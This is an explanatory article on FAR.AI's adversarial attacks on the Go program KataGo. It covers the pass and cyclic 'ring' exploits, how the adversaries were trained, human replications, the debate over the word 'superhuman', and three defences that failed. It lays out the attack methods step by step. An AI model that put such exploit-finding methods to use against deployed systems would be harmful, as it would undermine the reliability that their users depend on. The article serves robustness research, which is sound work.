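# The debate over what FAR.AI's Go exploits imply for AI safety

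## How Go programs work and how FAR.AI attacked them

KataGo is the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, and in ordinary games it is far stronger than any human. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at several universities and FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, trained programs that beat KataGo in most of their games against it, despite playing Go at roughly a beginner's level. A human amateur then learned their strategy and beat KataGo too. The debate over these results is about whether a system that becomes very skilled on average also becomes reliable in the situations that are hardest for it.

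Average-case performance is how well a system does in typical situations. Worst-case performance is how well it does in the hardest ones, including those an opponent has set up on purpose, and a robust system is one that does well even then. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) explain that if average-case gains carried over to the worst case, making systems more capable would also make them robust, and nobody would need separate research on robustness. They conclude from their Go games that the gains do not carry over by themselves.

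Researchers had known for years that adding imperceptible noise to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) recall that many expected such failures to disappear in more capable systems. That hope was reasonable. In 2020, Gleave had helped to show that one simulated humanoid robot could beat another by exploiting its weaknesses, but those robots were below human ability and may have been fragile only because they were not very good. Go programs offered a way to test that explanation because they played at a superhuman level.

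Gleave managed the Go project. He is FAR.AI's chief executive and founded it with Karl Berzins, according to the organisation's page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*. Tony Wang of MIT invented the search method behind the attack, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player then at FAR.AI, McGill University and the Mila institute, analysed the games. Stuart Russell and Sergey Levine of UC Berkeley advised. David Wu, who created KataGo, was not an author, but he advised the team and confirmed the weaknesses himself.

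### The rules that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Stones never move once placed. Stones of the same colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and takes its stones off the board.

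Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups will survive. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it. Such a group usually encloses two separate empty points, which the opponent would have to fill at the same time, and the rules allow only one stone per turn. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, even though its stones are still on the board. Good players leave dead groups where they are, since both sides can see how the capture would go. A player who misjudges a large group can lose dozens of points in one move.

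A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count. If they disagree, they can play on to settle it. Programs need a rule that works without discussion. KataGo's training used variants of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board after removing only the stones that an algorithm can prove dead. White also gets about seven points for moving second.

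### How KataGo chooses a move

A Go board has around 10^172 possible positions. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, Google executives said Go had too many possible moves for a machine to win by brute-force calculation (Fortune, 2016). AlphaGo and its successors instead combine a neural network with a selective search. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo's version.

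The network takes in a board position and produces two outputs that matter for play. The policy head (a "head" is an output branch of a network) gives every legal move a probability, a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The value head estimates who will win. Gleave and colleagues compare the policy to a player's intuition and the search to the player thinking through what would happen next.

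The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. It starts from the current board and walks down the tree, choosing at each position the move *c* with the highest score on this formula:

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions examined so far after move *c*, P(c) is the policy's probability for the move, N(c) is the number of times the search has already tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The left-hand term favours moves with a high average value so far, and the right-hand term adds a bonus for moves that the policy rates highly but the search has seldom tried. At the end of each walk, the search adds one new position to the tree, and the network's evaluation of it updates the averages for the moves that led there. When the budget runs out, KataGo generally plays the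 move it has examined most.

So the search depends on the network both to choose moves and to evaluate the positions they lead to. After 100 tries from a position, an untried move with a policy probability of 0.4 has a bonus of 4.4, while one with a probability of 0.001 has a bonus of 0.011, and the search will rarely try it. The value head evaluates the position where each line of play stops. If it misjudges a whole class of positions, more search helps only once it reaches far enough ahead for the mistake to become obvious.

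KataGo learns by self-play, starting from random moves and using no human games. After each batch of games, training adjusts the policy head to match the moves the search preferred, and the value head to predict who won. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training examples. Wu's original run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors (GPUs) and produced 4.2 million games. FAR.AI attacked a much later network, trained on about 57 million games with at least 15,881 GPU-days of computation.

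Wang and colleagues tested whether self-play, as carried out in practice, makes Go programs robust. One reason to expect that it would is that the program always faces an opponent trying to beat it, so it can learn from any weakness the opponent finds. Theorists have also proved that idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the proof does not cover the procedure used in practice.

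### Visits, and where play becomes superhuman

A Go program's search is measured in visits, the number of positions it examines before each move. More visits make it stronger, with strength rising roughly as the logarithm of the number of visits. Anyone who runs KataGo can choose how many visits it gets, so a claim to have beaten it means little unless the visit count is known.

Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 400-point gap means about ten wins for every loss. The best human was rated 3,845 at the time. They rated KataGo at about 2,738 with no search, the level of a weak professional. With 8 visits, its rating rose to about 3,063, which would place it among the world's top 500 players. By their estimate, it was superhuman beyond 128 visits and reached about 4,500 at 512. In the follow-up study of defences, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially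 Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues estimated that KataGo's newer networks are already superhuman at 64 visits.

These figures come from a chain of comparisons, since nobody has played KataGo against top professionals at each setting. The first link is ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. Wang and colleagues assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90 percent of the time, though they note that 20 wins out of 20 only supports a lower bound of about 83 percent. They then linked ELF to KataGo through games between programs. That step assumes that strength is transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), and their own attack shows that this can fail. It is still a fair approximation for programs playing ordinary Go, and the margin over humans is clearly large even without an exact threshold.

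Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone head start because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). The head start was worth about 17 points. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin lost the first game badly and won the next two.

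### The attack, step by step

The project grew out of a board position that Michael Dennis of UC Berkeley devised to confuse KataGo. Wang and colleagues show a hand-made position of this kind, in which Black wins by answering each white threat with the obvious connecting move. When KataGo plays both sides from there, Black loses 40 percent of the time. No real game would reach such a position, so to show that the weakness mattered in play, the team needed an opponent that could start from an empty board and lead KataGo into mistakes using only legal moves.

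They call that opponent the adversary, and the program it is trained to beat the victim. The attacker can run the victim's network on any position and see its output, but cannot access the weights, the learned numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this level of access. The victim is also frozen, meaning it does not learn from its losses. A human who fell for the same trick twice would presumably start to watch for it, so one can object that the contest is lopsided. Wang and colleagues reply that developers commonly train a model and then deploy it with fixed weights.

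The adversary is trained using KataGo's method with a few changes. Self-play is replaced by victim-play, in which the adversary repeatedly plays against a victim whose network is frozen. Training uses only the positions where it was the adversary's turn, because the aim is to exploit the victim rather than imitate it. The adversary's network starts from random weights and is small, needing about 1/48 as much computation per position as the main victim's.

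The team also had to change the search. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, because the opponent is itself. Those predictions would be wrong against a different opponent. In the search Wang devised, the adversary consults its own network on its own turns in the imagined line of play, and samples a move from the victim's policy network on the victim's turns. This underestimates the victim's strength, because the real victim also searches. The team built a second version that simulates the victim's whole search, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so they mostly used the first version, with 600 visits per move for the adversary.

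A network with random weights loses every game against a superhuman program, so it has little to learn from. The adversary got past this stage in two ways. First, it was trained with KataGo's method, which also has the network predict the final score and the owner of each point, so it could learn something even from a lost game. Second, it followed a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers publish old versions of the network from throughout its training, and the adversary started against weak ones and moved up when it won more than half its games. In the longest run, it worked through eleven networks that played without search, and then the team raised the last network's visits in steps from 2 to 131,072.

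The method found two exploits. The pass exploit tricks KataGo into passing while it is behind under computer scoring rules. The cyclic exploit gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which its network wrongly rates as safe, and then captures the ring. The adversary for the pass exploit took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13 percent of the victim's training compute. The adversary for the cyclic exploit took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14 percent. That is a substantial amount, about six years on a single GPU, and much of it was used to run the victim at high visit counts.

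### A circle of wins

Wang and colleagues had to rule out the possibility that their adversary beat KataGo just by playing better Go. A program trained for longer than KataGo, or trained more efficiently, could do that without revealing any particular weakness. Tracking how much compute the training used addresses part of this problem. They also looked for a circle of wins, as in rock-paper-scissors: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and human amateurs beat the adversary. Better play cannot explain such a circle, so the adversary must be winning through something specific to KataGo.

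The adversaries that beat KataGo lost easily to humans. An author who was a Go novice played both and won every game, by 36.5 and 65.5 points against the one that uses the cyclic exploit. The team then put that adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. The test was imperfect because the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' replies. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have helped much, because the adversaries already did poorly against other versions of KataGo.

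Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, so that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, occur at the lower levels of play. FAR.AI's result bears on this claim because it produced a cycle that includes a superhuman program.

### Why Go was meant to be a hard test

No practical program plays Go perfectly, so the team knew in advance that KataGo had weak spots, but not how hard they would be to find. Self-play should already have removed the easy ones, and as far as the team knows, none of the enthusiasts and professionals who had used KataGo since 2019 had exploited these flaws.

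FAR.AI's researchers chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to exploit. It was far stronger than humans, whereas language models in 2023 were still below human level at many tasks. A Go program also always faces an opponent, unlike an image classifier in ordinary use, so its average performance should be a better guide to its worst-case performance. Tseng and colleagues add that an attacker has few options on each turn, with at most 361 points to choose from and the option to pass. Robustness in Go also doesn't have to reduce skill, as it can in image recognition, since a perfect player would be impossible to exploit.

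Wang and colleagues argue that if an attack succeeds under these conditions, many other systems are probably vulnerable too. This inference depends on Go being a favourable case for robustness, and they concede that Go programs might instead be unusually fragile. Much of the later debate concerns that possibility.

The main events came in this order:

- November 2022: Wang and colleagues release the first version of their paper, which contains only the pass exploit.
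- 18 February 2023: the Financial Times reports that Pelrine has won 14 of 15 games against KataGo with the cyclic exploit, a date given by Choi, in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*.
- July 2023: Wang and colleagues present the full paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in Honolulu.
- June 2024: Tseng and colleagues publish their tests of three defences.

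## The 2022 and 2023 wins over KataGo and how they were read

Go players at first called the pass exploit a trick of the scoring rules, though some later took this back. The cyclic exploit was harder to dismiss because it wins by capturing stones. The debate then moved from whether the wins counted to what they implied about deep learning and the word "superhuman".

### How the pass exploit wins

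In the typical game that Gleave and colleagues describe, the adversary plays Black, secures one corner, and lets KataGo take the rest of the board. It also places a few stones inside KataGo's area that are so weak that two human players would agree they are dead. KataGo then passes, either first or in reply to the adversary's pass, and the two passes end the game.

The computer now scores the board under the team's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules. It first removes dead stones, but only those surrounded by a "pass-alive" group, meaning one that the opponent could never capture even if its owner passed on every turn. KataGo's surrounding groups in these games are strong but don't meet that standard, so Black's stray stones stay on the board.

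Next, the computer gives each occupied point to the colour of its stone. It gives a connected region of empty points to a colour only if no stones of the other colour touch it. The empty region in Black's corner touches only black stones, so Black gets all of it. The much larger empty area elsewhere touches both white stones and Black's stray stones, so neither player gets it. White gets only the points under its own stones, plus 6.5 points for moving second, and loses.

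If two humans disagreed about the stray stones, they would play on, and White would capture the stones. The adversary holds little of the board against an opponent who keeps playing. *Human games*, on FAR.AI's website, includes two games in which Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 253.5 and 314.5 points on a 361-point board.

Wang and colleagues report that their adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. When KataGo searched with 8 visits per move, it lost 15 percent of games to the adversary's usual search, but 88 percent when the adversary simulated KataGo's whole search.

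A hand-coded patch stopped the exploit by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly. Against the original, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits.

### The argument over the rules

Much of the early criticism appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, in a thread called *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. A commenter who plays a lot of Go argued that KataGo had played correctly. The black stones were dead and KataGo had nothing to gain by playing on, but an automatic scoring system then didn't credit it with the territory. Another commenter compared the result to inventing a rule that five stones in a row win and then boasting of beating KataGo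 under that rule. The wins would mean very little if KataGo had been trained under one set of rules and scored under another.

But KataGo had learned this game. Its training varied the rules at random and told the network which rules applied, as Wang and colleagues explain, and no rule set was more common than the one they used. David Wu estimated its share at a few percent of the training data. The share rises to 10 or even 20 percent if one includes rule sets that differ only in details that don't matter here. KataGo also has optional settings that make it pass more readily in games against people, but the team had switched them off. In the thread, one of the paper's authors added that KataGo would have lost the published games under every area-scoring rule set it had ever supported. (Area scoring counts a player's stones as well as the territory they surround.)

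A narrower version of the objection was that KataGo may have trained under more lenient rules than the ones used to score these games, since its training had excused players from capturing dead stones inside pass-alive territory. The commenter who argued this then looked up the definition, saw that the exemption did not cover these positions, and wrote that the researchers were "definitely onto something". The Go player's complaint was also retracted after someone pointed out that KataGo avoids the trap when it searches more. That is a good argument, because a program that had learned different rules would have no reason to avoid passing, however far ahead it searched.

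Other commenters, among them a user called ChristianKl, thought the behaviour was desirable. People use KataGo to play and study Go, and they would find it tiresome if the program captured every dead stone before it passed. On this view, KataGo had learned to do what its users want instead of maximising a score that is easy for computers to calculate, which is what AI safety researchers hope for. Gleave and colleagues reply that KataGo has no notion of how humans play, so the match with human custom is "largely a lucky coincidence". They concede that the custom may explain why the flaw lasted for years, because someone would probably have found and fixed it sooner if people had been able to win games this way.

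The most careful critic in the thread accepted all the facts about the rules but still saw no fault in KataGo. One of the authors had argued that training teaches the network to imitate the results of its own search, so if the search can find that passing loses, the network was trained to avoid passing. The critic answered that such positions may be so rare in self-play that the network had little chance to learn about them, and that programs use search to catch what the network misses.

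The critic compared KataGo to a driver on a road strewn with realistic dummies of children, where one in a thousand is a real child. A tired driver who goes by instinct will eventually hit one, while an alert driver will notice that something is odd and slow down. Driving schools could prepare people for this road, but only by taking attention away from more likely dangers or by making everyone drive slowly everywhere. Training KataGo to resist the exploit would involve a similar tradeoff. It could use up some of the network's capacity on detecting a trick that no human opponent can use, or it could make the program pass less readily, which would annoy its users.

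Wu seems to have taken a similar view. A commenter who followed the discussion on a Go programmers' chat server reported that Wu had tried to reproduce the attack and found that even a tiny amount of search stopped it. Wang and colleagues later listed Wu among those who had confirmed the weakness. Both reports could be true if Wu confirmed the mistake only in the network playing without search.

The objection about search mostly holds, although the one about the rules fails. The pass exploit exposes a gap in what KataGo's policy network learned, but a normal amount of search compensates for that gap, so the exploit is little evidence of how KataGo performs at the settings where it is superhuman. The team was already working on attacks that did not depend on a technicality.

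### How the cyclic exploit wins

To find one, the researchers trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post from February 2023, explains the resulting strategy as a recipe for human players:

1. Make a small group inside KataGo's area, with barely enough room to live.
2. Let KataGo surround it. The surrounding stones join up into a ring.
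3. Loosely surround the ring from the outside, so that it can't connect to the rest of KataGo's stones.
4. Fill the ring's liberties one at a time, and capture it.

KataGo has plenty of time to save the ring during the last two steps, but it plays elsewhere, often making the small, slack moves typical of a Go program that is far ahead. For most of the game its network estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when the game is already lost. The ring comes off the board under any rules, so the scoring dispute doesn't apply.

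The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of the following matches, which Wang and colleagues report:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is well beyond the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million, it examines almost 17,000 times as many positions as the adversary, and each move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. With only fifty games played at that setting, the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. More search helps KataGo, but no practical amount removes the weakness. The adversary gained nothing from using more than 600 visits, which suggests that it does not win by reading further ahead.

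A LessWrong commenter who had looked at one of the new games wrote that KataGo's blunder in it was serious enough that the complaint about technicalities no longer applied. The commenter found it unsurprising in theory that self-play left weaknesses, but was surprised that such a strong network made errors this severe.

### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine studied records of the adversary's games until he could play the strategy himself. He then tried it on JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that a person outside the team was running on the Go server KGS. It was the strongest bot there at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

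Pelrine also beat the same bot after giving it nine handicap stones, which were placed on the board before his first move. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to any human or machine. He also beat a newer KataGo network at 100,000 visits per move. He beat Leela Zero, another open-source program, at the same setting, and won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits. FAR.AI says he had no computer help in any of these games beyond having studied the adversary's game records.

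Pelrine had to recognise for himself, in each new position, how to build the trap and when to spring it, but press coverage in February 2023 was sometimes vague about this. The Financial Times broke the story. In retelling it, Vice wrote that Pelrine won "by using suggestions from another computer program", and concluded that Go programs are less sophisticated than people had been led to think. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* joked that humans stand no chance on their own but might win if they closely obey a machine's orders. A reader could easily have thought that a computer was feeding Pelrine moves.

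Pelrine told the Financial Times that the bot did not notice the danger even when the encirclement was nearly complete, and that a human would have spotted it easily. This contrast made the story striking, since KataGo had dozens of moves in which to detect the plan and still lost to it.

### What Russell and Marcus concluded

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the Financial Times the broadest interpretation. He said the wins pointed to a basic flaw in deep learning, which is that its systems understand only situations like those they have already encountered. He added that people had once again been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines", a remark Marcus quoted in *David beats Go-liath*. Russell is a co-author of the paper, so his assessment was not independent.

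Russell (2023) repeated the argument to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he said that an "average human player" could defeat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. He concluded that the apparently superhuman performance of deep learning systems "may sometimes be illusory", because these systems may fail in situations that differ from their training data.

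"Average" is an exaggeration. According to the LessWrong post, Pelrine was an estimated 6-dan amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess, and its readers probably couldn't do what he did. But the instructions are short, and other skilled players have since copied him. "Illusory" is a bigger problem, because KataGo's strength in ordinary games is real and the best professionals can't match it. The games are better evidence for Russell's explanation, that a network can fail badly on positions unlike those it has trained on, than for the idea that its skill was never there.

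Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, had always wondered whether AlphaGo understood Go deeply or just relied on enormous amounts of data. He had expected it to have trouble with strange styles of play outside the training set, and he saw the same kind of failure in driverless cars and the chatbots of the time. He argues that nobody can be sure such a system will apply what it knows in new circumstances, however good it looks. In his view, the "deep" in deep learning refers only to the number of layers in a network, not to depth of understanding.

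Marcus also fails to distinguish the two exploits. He writes that Pelrine's wins proved the strategy announced in late 2022 was no fluke, but the paper released that November contained only the pass exploit, which would not have beaten the KGS bot under human scoring. He quotes a message Adam Gleave sent him the same month, in which Gleave said that finding an attack "wasn't that hard" once a hand-made position had revealed major blind spots. This fairly described the pass exploit, but the cyclic exploit took about a hundred times as much computation.

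His warning about new circumstances does not depend on which exploit Pelrine used. One clear failure in a system this strong shows that playing well in familiar situations doesn't guarantee playing well in unfamiliar ones. Deep learning may not be to blame, because Go programs also share a network design and a training method, and these games alone are not enough to determine which one caused the failure. They also leave open whether KataGo lacks a concept of a safe group altogether, or has one that works almost everywhere but breaks on large rings.

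### Whether KataGo is superhuman

The LessWrong post's title gives its conclusion, that there are probably no superhuman Go programs if strong human players can reliably beat the strongest ones. The author had at first wrongly assumed that the adversary must be an excellent Go player and that no human could copy it. The post originally said that Go had been "un-solved", but the author renamed the post after readers objected that a solved game is one where the result of perfect play is known, which has never been true of Go on a full-sized board.

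A commenter called even the basic framing misleading, because a training run modelled on KataGo's own had found the weakness and humans had only carried out the plan. By the estimates then available, that run used between 7 and 14 percent of KataGo's training compute.

The post's author replied that people prepare for any serious match this way. Someone about to play the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would study his games with a computer and, if it found a refutation of one of his favourite openings, use it. If the person won, we would still say that they beat Carlsen. Players win by knowing something their opponent doesn't, and a win counts the same wherever that knowledge came from.

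The commenter thought there must be a limit to this. If someone queried a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times to find a line of play that defeats him, it would be doubtful whether the person or the machine had won. The author answered that nobody can memorise millions of variations, so the machine has to produce something short enough to learn and general enough to apply in new positions. When a human coach does that, we call it teaching strategy. The author also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness a poor player could exploit this way.

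Pelrine won the games himself, but that doesn't settle what to call KataGo. The effort needed to find the program's flaw matters for a separate question, which is how likely anyone was to discover it. Players had used KataGo for years without finding the flaw, so it took an extensive search to make the program beatable, though the knowledge was easy to pass on afterward.

Gleave and Wu have since qualified the description of strong Go programs as "superhuman". In July 2024, Gleave told Scientific American, in *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, that he had wrestled with whether the word applied and that his team had started saying "typically superhuman". Wu told the magazine that the programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Both descriptions fit the record better than simply calling the programs superhuman or not superhuman.

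## The repaired Go programs and the search for the cause

An exploit that worked only on KataGo would be weak evidence about deep learning in general. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the adversary that used the cyclic exploit, without retraining it, against two superhuman programs from other teams. It won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, compared with 97 percent against KataGo.

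A LessWrong commenter took these numbers to mean that one engine had a problem. Tony Wang replied that even 3.5 percent was far too much for an adversary that loses to novices. Someone who won 3.5 percent of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the best 250 players, and ELF is stronger than that human. The adversary had also won these games in the same way, by capturing a ring. The commenter retracted the objection and added that research on image classifiers should have been a warning, since attacks on one classifier often work on others.

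### The same mistake in other programs

The win rates were so low partly because the adversary predicted its opponents' replies with KataGo's network, as it had against humans, and was often wrong. It also seems to have memorised KataGo's habits. An experienced Go player who had watched its games noticed that it would often reach a winning position and then lose the advantage, sometimes several times, before it won. KataGo rarely punished these blunders, so the adversary never learned to avoid them. Another program can share KataGo's blind spot and still disrupt the attack by accident because it tends to play different moves.

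Human attackers are more careful once they are ahead, and their version of the exploit seems to transfer better to other programs. Wang and colleagues report that people have used it to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent. David Wu also entered ring positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another open-source program, and all three badly misjudged them.

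Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind separately attacked a private replica of AlphaZero, the self-taught successor to AlphaGo. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepMind's attacker won 90 percent of games against the replica without search and 65 percent against it with 800 visits. The DeepMind team published too little about the games to show whether the weakness was the same.

The ring problem also affects Go programs other than KataGo. The affected open-source programs all use convolutional networks and learned by self-play, and the closed ones probably do too. Either feature could be the cause.

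### How a network could miscount a ring

Wu suspected that the convolutional network was the cause. Such a network processes the board in layers, and in each layer a point receives information only from adjacent points. Information from the other side of the board has to pass through dozens of layers, which Wu compared to a game of telephone.

To judge whether a large group is in danger, the network must estimate how many liberties the group has. Wu proposed that KataGo had learned to pass running totals along the group. At each stone, the network would take the total from one side, add the empty points next to that stone, and pass the result to the stone on the other side.

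Suppose five stones stand in a line, and the first, third and fifth each touch one empty point, so the group has three liberties. The middle stone receives a total of 1 from the left and 1 from the right, and adding its own liberty gives the correct count of 3. The leftmost stone receives 2 from the right, and adding its own liberty again gives 3. The method also works on groups that branch, because every running total stops at the end of a branch.

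Now suppose 20 stones form a ring that also has three liberties. A total travelling clockwise returns to its starting point after 20 steps with a value of 3, then goes round again. After 40 steps, the clockwise and counterclockwise totals have each reached 6. At a stone with no liberties of its own, the network adds them and gets 12. The group looks safe by this count, but the opponent needs only three moves to capture it.

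A correct method would have to track which stones a total had already passed through. That uses more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn, and Wu thought ordinary games gave the network little reason to learn it. He estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. A notable case among top professionals comes up only every few years and is usually reported in the Go news. Tiny rings around a single point are common, but the network needs only a few layers to take in the whole shape.

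The LessWrong poster doubted that this was the full explanation, since KataGo correctly solves smaller problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supported his explanation, because KataGo fails specifically when a large ring is present. He had edited many of the misjudged positions so that the surrounding stones still enclosed the same group but no longer connected in a ring, and KataGo stopped misjudging them.

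Wang and colleagues found something similar inside the network. They compared its internal signals on two positions that were identical except for one stone, which completed a ring. The signals were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few differed sharply. Training KataGo to resist the exploit changed the same signals in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This is good evidence that the network reacts to the ring itself, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties the way Wu described.

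Wu said he had no direct confirmation of the counting method. He was more than 70 percent confident in the broader explanation that the failure comes from convolutional networks combined with a shortage of examples.

### Whether KataGo missed a natural concept

The miscounting theory led to a side argument about the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that some concepts describe the world so well that any capable learner will converge on them. A commenter thought KataGo was evidence against the hypothesis. Liberties are a very clear concept in a game with simple rules, yet KataGo seemed to have learned a concept that matches the real one in nearly every normal game but differs just enough for an opponent to exploit.

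Wu replied that the set of empty points next to a group and the sum you get by moving from stone to stone are both simple concepts. The first is more elegant mathematically, but the second is easier to compute. Programmers make the same mistake when their code explores a network of connections without recording where it has already been. Such code often works until it meets a loop. Large rings are so rare in normal play that a program can learn the easier concept.

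That seems right, but it weakens the hypothesis. If a learner settles on the correct concept only when its data contains enough cases that distinguish that concept from an easier substitute, convergence isn't guaranteed, and an adversary will look for the missing cases.

### Self-play as the cause

The rival explanation is that the weakness comes from the training method. Tony Wang noted that some specialists in multi-agent systems consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play can leave a program exploitable. In self-play, both sides have the same blind spots. If the program fails to recognize that a ring can be trapped, neither side will try to trap one, and the position will rarely appear in the training data.

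The two explanations are compatible. One commenter imagined a network that cannot recognise rings in general. After losing to rings in the top left corner, it might learn to be wary of that corner, and the attacker would switch to the top right. More training would then move the weakness around the board without removing it. Testing another kind of network could still help distinguish between the explanations, since it should do better if convolutions cause the weakness but fail too if self-play does.

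### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues ran that test in 2024, along with two others. They wanted a program that would not lose through mistakes a human could easily avoid, and that an attacker could not beat with little effort. None of their three defences met this standard. The table shows the results for newly trained adversaries, including one from the 2023 paper, all using 600 visits per move.

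| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
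| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

**Training on chosen positions.** KataGo's developers had started the first defence themselves in mid-December 2022, when they set 0.08 percent of its self-play games to begin from hand-written positions in which the cyclic exploit was already under way. Go players online found other ring positions, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, Wu saw KataGo's judgement of many such positions change dramatically, which fits his view that it had lacked examples. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won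 almost half its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The KataGo network of December 2023 had received more than twice as much of this training, but two new adversaries beat it. One used rings again, and the other used a new trick called the gift attack, which *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates. The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to capture one in return, but superko forbids the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life.

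Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. In the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*, he guessed that the network had overgeneralised, because the shape is fairly common and almost always harmless. The mistake lies only two or three moves ahead, so search corrects it more easily than a misjudged ring. A shortage of examples can explain the gift attack, but miscounted liberties cannot, because the attack involves no ring.

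In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times as much search as KataGo's newer networks need to be superhuman in ordinary play.

For the second defence, the team trained the 2022 KataGo network against the original adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated this process for nine rounds. In each defensive round, 18 percent of the network's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. Each new version, using 256 visits, soon won more than 95 percent of its games against that adversary. It also generally beat all the earlier adversaries.

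The final adversary in the series still won 42 percent of its games at 65,536 visits. To test the defended program against an attacker that had not taken part in the earlier rounds, the team trained one from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings. It still learned a ring attack and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, with less than 5 percent of the compute used to train the defended program. At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4 percent, so more search was an effective defense against this adversary, which it had not been against the original in 2022.

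The defence also made the network weaker in ordinary play. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network beat the defended one in 66 percent of games.

In the third defence, the team replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimated that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

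It misjudged rings too, even on boards as small as 11 by 11. The original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine repeated this attack by hand.

### What the transformer result settles

Convolutions are not necessary for the failure. A commenter called gwern, who had suspected they were, conceded the point in the *Beyond the Board* discussion but remarked that the attack on the transformer looked rather different. Wu answered that it made little sense to read much into the form an attack takes. Rings differ in size, in the space they enclose, in how many liberties each group has and in whether the group inside is alive, so the number of cases is enormous. Once an adversary finds a case that works, it gains little by looking for others.

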